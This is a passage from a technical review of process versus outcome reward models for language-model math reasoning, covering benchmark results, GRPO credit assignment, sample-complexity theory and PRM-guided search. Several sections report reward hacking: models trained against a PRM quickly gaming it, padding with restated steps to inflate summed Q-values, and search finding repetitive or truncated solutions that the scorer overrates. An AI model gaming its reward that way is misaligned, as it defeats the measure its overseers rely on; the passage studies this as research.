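Training against the process reward model (PRM) was at least as accurate as training on final answers, and somewhat more accurate when the answer was chosen by voting among several solutions. But training against an outcome reward model (ORM), which used no human step labels, was about as accurate as using the PRM with voting and more accurate with a single solution. On this evidence, step rewards caused little or no loss of accuracy on grade-school problems in 2022, and outcome labels could produce the same gain.

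### How the two results fit together

DeepMind's usually cited figures, 22.3% and 23.5%, compare two ways of training the model that writes solutions, while OpenAI's 78.2% and 72.4% compare two ways of choosing among solutions. When Uesato and colleagues used their PRM and ORM to choose among the imitation model's solutions, final-answer error was 14.1% with the PRM and 14.8% with the ORM. This difference favors the PRM, as OpenAI's does, but is much smaller.

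*Let's Verify Step by Step* lists three differences from DeepMind's study that could explain the size of the advantage for step labels: a more capable base model, much more human feedback and harder problems. The extra feedback probably matters, because DeepMind's PRM had few step labels to add to what it inherited from the ORM. However, step labels gave better results in OpenAI's small experiment even with one solution per problem, so the advantage doesn't require hundreds of thousands of labels.

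DeepMind's way of choosing an answer may also have hidden part of the difference between the two methods. DeepMind combined reward-model scores with voting over 96 solutions, so when most solutions agreed, the right answer would usually still be chosen even with a bad reward model. OpenAI picked the highest-scoring of 1,860 solutions, so one badly misjudged solution could make the final answer wrong.

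Easy problems alone can't explain why DeepMind found so little difference, because *Math-Shepherd* found in 2023 that its PRM beat an ORM on GSM8K as well as MATH. The gap again widened as the number of solutions rose. Its automatic labels also did better on MATH than PRM800K's human labels. The researchers attributed this to having four times as much data, and to a mismatch between the GPT-4 solutions that people had labelled and the solutions of the weaker open models in their test. OpenAI had tested its PRM in the most favourable case, on solutions from the same model that had produced the labelled ones.

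### Comparisons with shared base models

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained PRMs and ORMs from the same base models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, both on data from PRM800K, in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*. The reward models chose among 16 solutions to each GSM8K or MATH problem. When they output only a score, the PRMs did better than the ORMs, and the smaller ORM did worse than majority voting. When they wrote out a check of the solution before scoring it, both kinds improved and the ORM was slightly ahead.

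The shared data make this a cleaner test than OpenAI's large one, but it isn't neutral, because OpenAI considered the data set, PRM800K, unsuitable for training an ORM on its own. The ORMs that wrote out their checks still did well, so step labels may mainly help reward models that don't reason before they score. Lee and colleagues also found no general advantage for PRMs across 14 subjects beyond mathematics competitions and textbooks.

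Lee and colleagues attribute part of the PRMs' trouble to the length of solutions. A PRM usually rejects a solution if it finds any step bad, so each extra step is another chance to reject a good solution by mistake. If a PRM wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, and these mistakes are independent, it accepts a sound solution of 10 steps 82% of the time and one of 50 steps only 36% of the time. Lee and colleagues also prove a more general version. If the errors at different steps are not too strongly correlated, a PRM's expected squared error, measured on the logarithm of its score, grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. The bound for an ORM doesn't depend on length.

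Lee and colleagues also looked at the 15.3% of ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. PRMs were especially bad at predicting that these answers were right, and larger PRMs were worse than smaller ones. The researchers treat such solutions as recoveries from a mistake, but some may have reached the right answer by luck. A PRM is wrong to reject a solution that corrected its mistake, but process supervision is meant to reject one in which two errors happened to cancel out. A test based on final answers counts both rejections as failures. When the researchers replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, the accuracy of the ORMs fell sharply, so the ORMs weren't simply recognizing memorized answers.

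### Training small models on steps, results or both

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, ran the kind of test that OpenAI's claim needed, though with a very small model. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has about half a billion parameters, on GSM8K and varied only the reward. The outcome reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. For the process reward, a program compared the model's calculations with those in the reference solution and awarded the fraction that matched, with a penalty for running to more than 1.5 times the reference's number of steps. Mixed rewards combined the two:

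$$R = \lambda R_{\text{process}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{outcome}}$$

Accuracy is on all 1,319 test problems. The share of valid traces, meaning traces without contradictions or unsupported jumps, comes from 45 of them.

| Reward | Accuracy | Valid traces |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.13% | 56% |
| Process only | 63.73% | 22% |
| $\lambda = 0.9$ | 61.10% | 60% |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 57.40% | Not measured |
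| $\lambda = 0.1$ | 49.30% | Not measured |
| Outcome only | 53.75% | 40% |

The process reward beat the outcome reward by 10 points, probably because a weak model rarely gets hard problems right. If it has a 10% chance of solving a problem, all five of its attempts in a training round will fail 59% of the time. When that happens, the outcome reward gives all five the same score, while the process reward can still score a nearly right attempt above a hopeless one.

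According to the abstract, process rewards produced more valid reasoning steps and solution lengths closer to the reference, but the paper's measurements show the reverse. The process-only model had the fewest valid traces, about 10 of the 45, compared with 18 for the outcome-only model. Its solutions were also the furthest from the reference length and sometimes repeated steps.

The reward may have encouraged this. Suppose the reference has three steps and the model writes three, two of them right, for a reward of 0.67. If the model repeats a right step and the program counts the repeat, the reward rises to 0.75, or three out of four, and the length penalty doesn't start until the fifth step. A small weight on the final answer seems to have helped, since the mix with $\lambda = 0.9$ lost less than three points of accuracy and had the most valid traces.

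The mix with $\lambda = 0.1$ did worse than the outcome reward alone, which Palandye and colleagues attribute to conflicting signals. They ran each condition only once, so this and the other differences could also be due to chance. In the accuracy test, the untrained model had to answer without writing out any reasoning, which exaggerates the gain from every kind of training. The last calculation in a reference solution usually gives the final answer, so the "process-only" reward probably included some outcome supervision.

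Training against a learned judge of steps has been less reliable. Gadetsky and colleagues also changed only the source of the reward between runs. They used a training method from *Stop Summation* (2025), in which the worst step determines the value of the whole solution. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model trained on their label-free PRM averaged 4 points higher across three benchmarks than the same model trained on answer checks. But two 7-billion-parameter models trained against the PRM that had learned from human labels began reward hacking so quickly that the researchers couldn't evaluate them. One of the two also began reward hacking before training ended when it was trained against the label-free PRM.

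*Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) describes an attempt to use a language model to judge early steps and give partial rewards for them. The researchers dropped it because a simple reward for the final answer worked better. In *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), adding scores from a process reward model improved accuracy only after a correction stopped the scores from rewarding fluent solutions with wrong answers.

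Fluent text is less likely to inflate scores from Palandye and colleagues' program than scores from a PRM, because the program compares numbers with a reference. But the program needs a worked solution to every training problem, and it may give no credit for a valid method that the reference doesn't use. The accuracy gain from step rewards in small models may therefore be real but provide little evidence about training larger models against a PRM.

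### What GSM8K and MATH can still measure

By 2024, GSM8K left little room for improvement. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), a version of Gemini Pro fine-tuned for the task reached 92.7% with majority voting over 64 solutions. Weighting the votes with the best PRM raised this to 93.6%, or 12 more problems. Weighting them with a PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels gave no improvement over majority voting.

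The best PRM improved the same model from 67.2% to 69.4%, or 11 problems, on the 500 MATH problems that OpenAI had set aside, now a standard test called MATH500. With 500 problems and scores near 70%, each result has a standard error of about 2 points from chance alone, so a 2.2-point gain is weak evidence. OpenAI's 5.8-point lead is stronger evidence. Both collections can still distinguish between very small models, as the spread from 49% to 64% in Palandye and colleagues' experiment shows, but a strong model already solves almost all of GSM8K, which leaves little room for better supervision to raise its score.

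Models have much more room for improvement when their reasoning is graded as well as their answers. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), people graded solutions to olympiad-level problems by models trained on outcomes, such as DeepSeek-R1. The final answer was right in 80.1% of solutions, but the reasoning was sound in only 39.7%, which implies that about half of the correct answers had unsound reasoning (trace error). This doesn't show that outcome training caused the bad reasoning, because there was no comparable model trained on steps. Olympiad problems also demand fuller arguments than grade-school ones.

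*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) found a similar gap when models had many attempts at each problem. The share of problems with at least one right answer kept rising with more attempts, but the share with at least one right answer reached by sound reasoning was much lower and levelled off as attempts approached 64.

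## How a reward for the result reaches the individual steps

A check of the final answer produces one number for a solution that may be thousands of tokens long, and training has to turn that number into a change in the probability of every token. Working out which steps helped or hurt the result is called credit assignment. If results carry enough information about the steps, labelling each step adds expense but little benefit. Theorists have found that results carry enough information under some conditions but not others.

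### Value, Q-function and advantage

Reinforcement learning describes credit with three quantities. For a language model, the state $s$ is the problem plus everything the model has written so far, and the action $a$ is the next step. If $R$ is the total reward still to come and $\pi$ is the policy, then

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R \mid s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R \mid s,a], \qquad A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

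The value $V$ is the policy's expected reward from this point on. The Q-function gives the expected reward if the policy takes a particular step and then continues as usual. The advantage $A$ is the Q-function minus the value, so it measures how much better or worse that step is than the policy's average choice at that point. If the only reward is 1 for a right final answer, the value is the probability of finishing with the right answer.

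In the earlier example, a $40 shirt is 25% off and delivery is $5. Suppose the policy gets the $10 discount right 75% of the time, and then reaches the right total in 80% of those cases. Otherwise it writes $8, but corrects the error and reaches the right total in 20% of those cases. Its value at the start is 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.65. The correct step has a Q-value of 0.80 and an advantage of +0.15. The wrong step has a Q-value of 0.20 and an advantage of −0.45. Weighted by how often the policy takes each step, the advantages average out to zero.

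All three quantities depend on the policy. If the policy never corrected a wrong discount, the Q-value of writing $8 would fall to 0, even though the step would be no more wrong than before. A step can also be nonsense and have a high Q-value, like the face-mask step, where a day has two days but the resulting number is right.

### The same credit for every token

Older methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) train a second network, called a critic, to estimate the value at each point in a solution. DeepSeek's method for R1-Zero, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has no critic. It estimates value only at the start of the problem, using the average reward of a group of attempts.

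If 2 of 8 attempts are right, the mean and standard deviation are the same as for 4 of 16, so every token of a right answer gets about +1.73 and every token of a wrong one about −0.58. In general, if a share $p$ of the attempts is right, the two numbers are

$$A_{\text{right}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

| Right answers out of 8 | Each token of a right answer | Each token of a wrong answer |
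|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A rare success therefore gets a large boost, and a rare failure gets a large penalty. Within an attempt, though, GRPO gives every step the same score. If one of the two right solutions first calculates the discount as $8 and then corrects itself, the mistake and the correction both get +1.73. A good first step in one of the six wrong solutions gets −0.58.

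This can still work because the errors average out. In a large group with 65% right answers, each right attempt gets +0.73 and each wrong one gets −1.36. Attempts that include the $8 discount succeed 20% of the time, so the average credit for that step is 0.20 × 0.73 − 0.80 × 1.36, or about −0.94. Attempts with the correct discount average about +0.31. These averages equal the true advantages, −0.45 and +0.15, divided by the standard deviation of 0.48. The result of one attempt is a very noisy estimate of each step's advantage, so training needs many attempts to separate the steps that helped from those that were merely present.

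Averaging over many attempts removes the effect of luck on a step's credit, but it doesn't correct other errors in that credit. In a price calculation, a step that applies the wrong discount loses credit because it usually leads to a wrong total. If a wrong step reliably leads to the right answer, training on more attempts will only reinforce it more consistently.

### Attempts that begin the same way

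Attempts in a group often start with the same words, so GRPO can tell steps apart to some extent. Suppose four of the eight attempts share an opening sentence, including the two correct ones. The opening gets +1.73 from each correct attempt and −0.58 from each of the other two, an average of +0.58. A rollout label for that sentence would be 0.5, since half of its continuations succeed. Putting 0.5 into GRPO's formula gives the same value, (0.5 − 0.25) / 0.43 = +0.58.

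In *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, Sullivan and Koller (2025) prove that training with GRPO on results alone produces exactly the same update as training on certain step rewards. They define a step as a stretch of text that a set of attempts share, and its reward as the average result of those attempts. GRPO therefore gets a crude set of rollout labels without sampling any extra continuations.

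The proof assumes one update per batch of attempts and a version of GRPO that gives every token in the group equal weight. The original formula divides each attempt's contribution by its length, so a token in a 2,000-token wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty of a token in a 200-token one. The shared text must also match token for token. After an attempt diverges from all the others, its remaining tokens are rewarded or penalized only for its own result. Sullivan and Koller found that overlap was common when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with groups of 6 and 36 attempts. In a trace of many thousands of tokens, though, most of the reasoning presumably comes after the last shared token.

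These implicit step rewards aren't quite advantages either. GRPO compares every stretch of text with the average of the whole group, not with the expected reward just before that stretch. If all four attempts with the good opening continue with the same pointless sentence, that sentence also gets +0.58, although its advantage is zero. This bonus is noise in a single update, but it evens out over many updates because any other sentence in that position would get the same bonus.

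Sullivan and Koller see a different defect. A shared step enters the update once for every attempt that contains it, so common openings carry more weight than rare ones. In their example, a successful attempt shares its first tokens with attempts that did badly. The update makes those tokens less likely, so the model is also less likely to produce the successful solution again. Their modified method, λ-GRPO, corrects for how many attempts share each step. They report that it roughly doubled the speed of training and improved accuracy. A low score for an opening that mostly fails can be reasonable, but with only six attempts in a group, one success among failures may reflect the sample more than the quality of the opening.

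### When results contain enough information

A separate line of theory concerns how much data a learner needs. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step* considers a fixed set of $n$ runs of $H$ steps each, produced by an old policy. Every step has a true reward, but the learner sees only the total for each run. It fits a function $\hat r$ that assigns a reward to each step, minimizing the squared error between the sum of these rewards over each run and the observed total. It can then train a new policy on the estimated rewards as if someone had labelled the steps.

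The danger is that $\hat r$ fits the old runs and misjudges the new policy. Write $J(\pi)$ for the true average total reward of a policy and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ for the average that the estimated rewards predict. Theorem 1 says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions the learner considers, which must include the true one, and $\lesssim$ means the inequality holds up to a constant. To find the coverage coefficient $C$, we take each state and action and divide the probability that the new policy reaches that state and takes that action by the same probability for the old policy. $C$ is the largest of these ratios, so it is large if the new policy often does something the old one rarely did.

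The number of runs needed to keep the error fixed is proportional to $H^3C$, where $H$ is the number of steps. If $C$ stays the same, twice as many steps need eight times as many runs, which is a substantial increase but still polynomial. Standard guarantees for learning from step rewards also depend on $C$, so the paper concludes that outcome supervision is in principle no harder than step supervision, apart from some powers of $H$.

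It is surprising that single steps are enough to define $C$, because the learner only sees totals for complete runs, so one would expect to need the ratio for complete runs. That ratio can be much larger. Suppose a run has ten decisions with two options each, and the situation at each decision doesn't depend on earlier choices. If the old policy chooses at random and the new one always picks the first option, the ratio is 2 for any single step but $2^{10}$, or 1,024, for the complete run.

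Road journeys illustrate the idea of the proof. Suppose two roads lead into a town and two lead out, and we know only the total time of each journey. Our data include all four combinations of a road in and a road out. If a model predicts all four totals correctly, its error must be the same for both roads in, and the opposite for both roads out. For example, it might add five minutes to each road in and take five minutes off each road out. These errors cancel because every journey uses one road in and one road out, so the predictions remain correct for a driver who prefers a different combination.

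The proof applies this argument to every state that the old policy visits often. If the total errors are small, the errors before such a state can't vary much from run to run, and neither can the errors after it. The old policy may visit other states too rarely for this to hold, but the new policy visits those states at most $C$ times as often as the old one does.

The example also shows that the learner can predict the total time of every journey correctly and still be wrong about every road. The theorem guarantees good predictions of the total reward, but not correct labels for individual steps. The equivalence is about how well a policy can score and does not cover trace error.

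### Text that never meets again

The argument depends on different paths reaching the same state, as journeys meet in a town. A language model's state contains all the preceding text, so two solutions that differ in their first word can never reach the same state. The coverage of the last step therefore equals the coverage of the whole run. In the example with ten choices, $C$ rises from 2 to 1,024, and it doubles with each further choice.

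*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step* acknowledges this when it discusses direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on people's preferences between whole responses. The problem comes from how the theory describes text, so it applies equally to training on answer checks. The theorem is still true for language models, but the amount of data it requires may be absurdly large. The standard guarantees for step rewards use the same $C$ and become just as weak, so this doesn't prove that step labels are better.

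In practice a network doesn't treat every wording as a new situation. "Therefore x = 5" and "so x equals 5" lead to much the same continuations, and a model that treats them alike can apply what it learns about one to the other, so in a sense its paths do meet again. How close this brings real training to the favourable case has to be tested by experiment, because it doesn't follow from the theorem.

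The fixed collection of old runs is another difference from the training of reasoning models, which keep generating new attempts. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that chooses what to try next and sees only the total reward. Their algorithm gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy after a number of runs that grows roughly as

$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\, d\, H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

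where $d$ measures the complexity of the functions it has to learn, and $C_{\text{cov}}$ measures how well one well-chosen mixture of data could cover everything the available policies might do. This is within about a factor of $H$ of a known result for step rewards.

The algorithm has to estimate the step rewards and the values together. Chen and colleagues show that fitting the rewards first and then exploring based on that fit can fail completely. A wrong reward estimate may lead the learner to states where nothing it observes would correct the estimate, however much data it collects.

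### A case where step feedback is exponentially better

Chen and colleagues also prove that learning from outcome feedback can take far more runs than learning from a reward after each step. They construct two-step problems in which the learner already knows where each action leads but doesn't know the reward. The reward depends on $d$ numbers through a generalized linear function (a weighted sum passed through a simple curve). With a reward after each step, a learner can get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy in about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ runs. With only the total reward, any method that gets within 0.1 of the best policy at least three-quarters of the time needs a number of runs that grows exponentially in $d$.

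When the learner sees only the total reward, the problem is as hard as a known guessing game in which most guesses earn the same reward, so a failed guess gives almost no hint about where to look next. The problem has only two steps, so a long chain of reasoning can't explain the difficulty.

This doesn't contradict the positive result, which guarantees efficient learning only when $C_{\text{cov}}$ is small. In the constructed problems, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is presumably very large. The example shows that outcome rewards are not always as informative as step rewards. However, it was built to be hard, and nobody has shown that mathematical reasoning resembles it.

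### Steps far from the answer

Distance from the result may cause trouble of its own. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, a preprint, asks how many results a person would need to tell whether step $t$ of an $H$-step process was good or bad. If a fraction $\eta$ of the difference survives each later step, the number is at least

$$n \ge \frac{(1-e)^2}{\eta^{\,H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

where $e$ is the error the test may make and $\Delta^2$ measures how far apart the good and bad versions are right after the step. With $\Delta^2 = 0.1$ and a million results, the test can reach back about 110 steps if $\eta$ is 0.9, but only 32 if it is 0.7. Doubling the number of results adds about seven steps in the first case and two in the second.

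Sampling many continuations from the same point helps less than it seems to, because their results tend to be correlated. Emadi calculates that with a correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited number of continuations is worth no more than ten independent ones. Other researchers had found that critics trained on final results give nearly the same estimate for all early steps. Emadi offers the same correlation as an explanation for this, and says that such an estimate may be the best available from the data.

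This argument assumes that the difference between a good step and a bad one fades with each later step. That is plausible for a model that checks its work, since both may soon lead to the same place. But in that case the bad step hardly affects the result, and a developer who cares only about results loses little by missing it. An uncorrected arithmetic error, by contrast, carries through every later line to the answer, so the signal doesn't fade.

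The test also uses only the results, while a reward model takes the steps as input too. It may detect an early mistake because the same mistake appeared near the end of other solutions in its training data. DeepMind's ORM was trained only on final answers, yet it agreed with human step labels surprisingly often. The bound therefore limits only what the results can reveal about one particular step, and a model may still learn about steps in general from results.

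Another claimed separation is harder to accept. In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) claims that learning to verify solutions from results takes about $n/\ln n$ times as many examples as learning from step labels, where $n$ is now the number of steps. For 20 steps, the ratio would be 6.7. Guo reasonably assumes that different models can reach the same distribution of final answers by different reasoning. But for $T$ examples, the thesis's upper bound on the error with step labels is a multiple of $n\ln(T/n)/T$, and its lower bound on the error with results is the same multiple of $n\ln T/T$. These bounds are nearly equal, so they don't imply a gap that grows with $n$. Guo also reports a measured ratio of 4.8 on MATH, which could be correct but doesn't make the derivation valid.

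### Paying for progress

Developers who turn results into step rewards can reward a step's Q-value, which is the chance of success after the step, or its advantage, which is how much the step changes that chance. Rollout labels estimate the Q-value. At any one point in a solution, the two measures rank the possible next steps in the same order, because they differ only by the chance of success before the step, which is the same for every option. The choice matters when training adds up the rewards along a solution.

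Suppose the only reward comes at the end, and each step fully determines the next state, as it does when a model adds text to a page. The Q-value of a step is then the value of the state it leads to, and its advantage is the value after the step minus the value before it. When we add these differences along a solution, every intermediate value cancels:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} A(s_t,a_t) = R - V(s_1)$$

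The starting value is the same for all attempts at a problem, so the attempts with the highest totals are exactly those with the best results. Q-values don't cancel when added up. Here is a correct solution to the shirt problem that includes a useless line, with invented values for the later steps.

| Step | Chance of success before | Q-value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The discount is $10 | 0.65 | 0.80 | +0.15 |
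| Restates the question | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| The reduced price is $30 | 0.80 | 0.95 | +0.15 |
| The total is $35 | 0.95 | 1.00 | +0.05 |
| Sum | | 3.55 | +0.35 |

Without the restatement, the advantages still add up to 0.35, but the sum of the Q-values drops to 2.75. A model trained on the summed Q-values therefore gets 0.80 for a restatement that adds nothing to the solution. It could get even more by restating the question ten times at the start, at 0.65 each, and then writing the wrong discount (0.20) and the wrong total (0). That failed solution gets 6.70, more than twice as much as a short correct one, even though its advantages add up to −0.65.

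Fixing the number of steps would stop the padding, but Q-values can still rank steps wrongly. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step* proves this with a two-step example. The first step leads to state b or state c and earns nothing. In b, the good action earns 1 and the bad one 0. In c, the good action earns 2/3 and the bad one 1/2. The best plan is to go to b and earn 1. Suppose the Q-values come from a weak policy that goes to b and would take the bad action in either state.

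| Plan | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to b, then the good action | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Go to c, then the good action | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

Rewarding each step with its Q-value favours going to c, which loses a third of the available reward. The Q-values include the weak policy's expected reward from c at the first step, and then the full actual outcome at the second. The advantage at the second step includes only the improvement over the weak policy's expected reward.

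The paper proves that rewarding steps with the advantages of any policy $\mu$, however bad, leads to the same best policy as the original reward. For any policy $\pi$, the average sum of $\mu$'s advantages equals $J(\pi) - J(\mu)$, where $J$ is the average original reward. Since $J(\mu)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, a policy that maximizes the sum also maximizes the original reward. Using estimated advantages causes some loss, which grows with the number of steps, the errors in the estimates and poor coverage.

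The guarantee applies to the sum over the whole run. The first step alone still has a higher advantage if it goes to c (1/2, compared with 0 for b), because the weak policy would waste the opportunity in b. A method like MONA, which passes no credit back from later steps, would choose c if it used these numbers as its approval. The theorem therefore relies on passing credit back from later steps, while the safety argument for process-based supervision depends on cutting that credit off. In this setting, a step reward is sound if it leads to the best result, even if it doesn't reward sound reasoning.

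Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues had already built step rewards from advantages in *Rewarding Progress* (2024). Their process advantage verifiers (PAVs) are models that predict how much a step changes the chance of success for a second policy, which they call the prover. If $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\mu$ is the prover, the combined reward for a step is

$$Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha A^\mu(s,a)$$

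with $\alpha$ setting the weight of the advantage. They use a separate prover because the policy's own advantages would add nothing on average. As the GRPO arithmetic shows, the result already supplies those, if noisily. The prover also has to be of roughly the right ability. One that can recover from any mistake will succeed after good and bad steps alike, and one that can't solve the problem at all will fail after both, so either way the advantages are close to zero. A prover in between can separate the steps, and Setlur and colleagues found that it may even be weaker than the policy it helps to train.

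Searching for answers with PAVs improved final-answer accuracy by more than 8% over searching with ORMs and used computing power 1.5 to 5 times as efficiently. In reinforcement learning, PAVs improved final-answer accuracy by more than 6% and reached a given accuracy with a fifth to a sixth of the samples.

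## Using step scores to choose among answers

Developers can also use a PRM after training, without changing the policy's weights. The policy writes several solutions to a problem, or several versions of each step, and the PRM's scores determine which to keep. Best-of-N and weighted voting use the scores only after the solutions are finished, while beam search and tree search use them to guide the policy as it writes.

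### Picking from finished solutions

In best-of-$N$, the policy generates $N$ separate solutions. The program combines the PRM's step scores into one score per solution and returns the solution with the highest score. This requires generating $N$ times as much text as a single answer and running the PRM on every solution. Majority voting generates the same amount of text but doesn't need a PRM.

Weighted voting keeps all the solutions, adds up the scores of those that give the same answer, and picks the answer with the largest total. If solution $i$ gives the answer $a_i$ and has the score $s_i$, the chosen answer is

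$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\,a_i=a} s_i$$

If every score is 1, this is majority voting.

The earlier example was a $40 shirt with 25% off and $5 for delivery. Suppose three solutions calculate the discount as $8 and get $37, two get the right total of $35, and a sixth, neatly written, leaves out the delivery charge and gets $30.

| Answer | Scores | Votes | Highest score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
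| $37 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| $35 | 0.8, 0.7 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| $30 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Majority voting picks $37, best-of-N picks $30 and weighted voting picks $35, which is correct. Weighted voting succeeds here because the PRM gives the $37 solutions low scores and only one solution, which the PRM overrates, reaches $30. If each $37 solution had scored 0.6, their total would have been 1.8 and weighted voting would also have picked $37.

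Uesato and colleagues found that weighted voting gave about one point less final-answer error than taking the top-scored solution. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) tested several implicit PRMs, and some of them did worse than majority voting when used alone to pick a solution but better when used to weight the votes. The pattern also appears outside mathematics. In *MedPRMBench* (2026), with 64 solutions to each medical exam question, the PRM was unreliable at picking the single best solution, but adding its scores to voting helped a little. Both kinds of voting need answers that a program can match, so unlike best-of-N, they can't be used to choose between two proofs or two essays.

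### Searching while the solution is being written

Beam search uses the scores after every step. With a budget of 16 and four continuations per path, it works like this:

1. The policy writes 16 possible first steps.
2. The PRM scores them, and the program keeps the best four.
3. The policy writes four possible next steps for each of those, which makes 16 again.
4. The program repeats the scoring and cutting until the solutions end, then chooses among them, for example by weighted voting.

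If the solutions are equally long, the policy writes about as much text with this method as with best-of-16. Ideally, less of that text continues solutions that have already gone wrong. The program cannot return to a path after dropping it.

Lookahead search is a variant that has the policy continue each candidate for $k$ more steps and uses the PRM's score at that point to judge the original step. It takes about as much compute as generating $N(k+1)$ solutions, instead of $N$.

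Monte Carlo tree search can return to earlier branches. In each round, the program follows a branch through the tree of steps written so far, favouring branches that have scored well but sometimes choosing ones it has rarely tried. The policy then continues the branch to a final answer. The PRM scores the finished solution, and the program updates the average score of every step in it. The compute needed depends on the number of rounds, since each one may require writing most of a solution.

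In early experiments at DeepMind, Uesato and colleagues found that final-answer error rose by 1 to 2 points when they used a reward model to choose after every step instead of among whole solutions. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, got more mixed results with Google's PaLM 2 on MATH. Beam search clearly beat best-of-N at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew towards 256 solutions, and it often fell behind. Lookahead search generally did worst for the compute it used. Beam search helped on fairly hard problems, where the policy rarely finds the answer unaided, but on easy problems it got worse as the budget grew. No method helped much on the hardest fifth of problems.

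Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, compared the methods on 23 mathematics tests, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and its matching PRM.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Perfect choice among 8 solutions | 79.8% |
| Best-of-8, using the last step's score | 72.7% |
| Beam search, keeping 4 paths | 71.9% |
| Majority vote over 8 solutions | 71.4% |
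| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Always extending the highest-scored partial solution | 46.0% |

Neither beam search nor Monte Carlo tree search differed significantly from best-of-8, although both generated far more text. The PRM's score had a correlation of about 0.5 with a correct final answer near the end of a solution, but only 0.37 ten steps earlier. Methods that act on early scores therefore use the PRM when it is less reliable. Monte Carlo tree search may have partly avoided this problem because it uses only the scores of finished solutions.

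### Finding the scorer's mistakes

A larger pool of solutions is more likely to contain a right one, but also a wrong one that the PRM scores far too highly. This can lead to over-optimization, where the highest score keeps rising as the pool grows but the chosen answers stop getting better.

Suppose correct solutions score about 0.9, and one solution in 1,000 contains a trick that earns 0.99 for a wrong answer. Best-of-N picks such a solution whenever one is among the samples, which has a 1% chance of happening with 10 samples, about 10% with 100, and about 63% with 1,000. Voting is much less vulnerable to such tricks because rare solutions add few votes, but with enough samples it selects the policy's most common answer, even if that answer is wrong.

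When Snell and colleagues searched harder, some of these mistakes led to solutions that ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others to solutions only one or two steps long. A PRM trained on PRM800K was so easy to exploit, even with best-of-N, that they switched to rollout labels. They suspected that the solutions in PRM800K, which GPT-4 wrote, were too different from PaLM 2's.

A step-by-step search can also discard every path that could still have succeeded. If each step has a 3% chance of this, a 20-step search fails this way 46% of the time. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) proves lower bounds on this kind of failure when scores contain random noise. The failure is most likely when few candidates are good. Suppose the true value of one good step is two standard deviations of the noise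 above that of each bad step. A single bad step will outscore it 8% of the time, but at least one of 15 bad steps will outscore it about 41% of the time. Sampling more candidates adds both good and bad steps, so it can help or hurt.

Keeping more paths protects against some errors, but the number needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs a case with $H$ steps where beam search drops every path with the right beginning unless it keeps more than $2^{H/2-1}$ paths. With 20 steps, that is more than 512 paths.

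Joo and Klabjan try to make better use of the paths that the program does keep. Similar partial solutions probably share the same scoring error, so their method subtracts a penalty for similarity. It keeps the set of paths with the highest value of

$$\sum_i s_i - B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}}$$

where both sums run over the set, $K_{ij}$ is the similarity of two paths, from 0 to 1, and $B$ sets the penalty. With $B = 0.1$, two identical paths scoring 0.90 and 0.89 are worth 1.79 − 0.20 = 1.59. Replacing the second with a completely different path that scores 0.85 gives 1.75 − 0.14 = 1.61, so the program keeps the more varied pair.

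The paper reports average improvements of 17% to 35% over ordinary beam search, but these are relative gains, and very low scores on hard competition problems inflate them. On GSM8K and MATH500, the change ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 4.4. Ordinary beam search lost to best-of-N in nine of 16 comparisons and won five. Four of its wins came with the weaker policy at the larger budget, so a bigger budget doesn't always favour best-of-N.

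### Where accuracy stops rising

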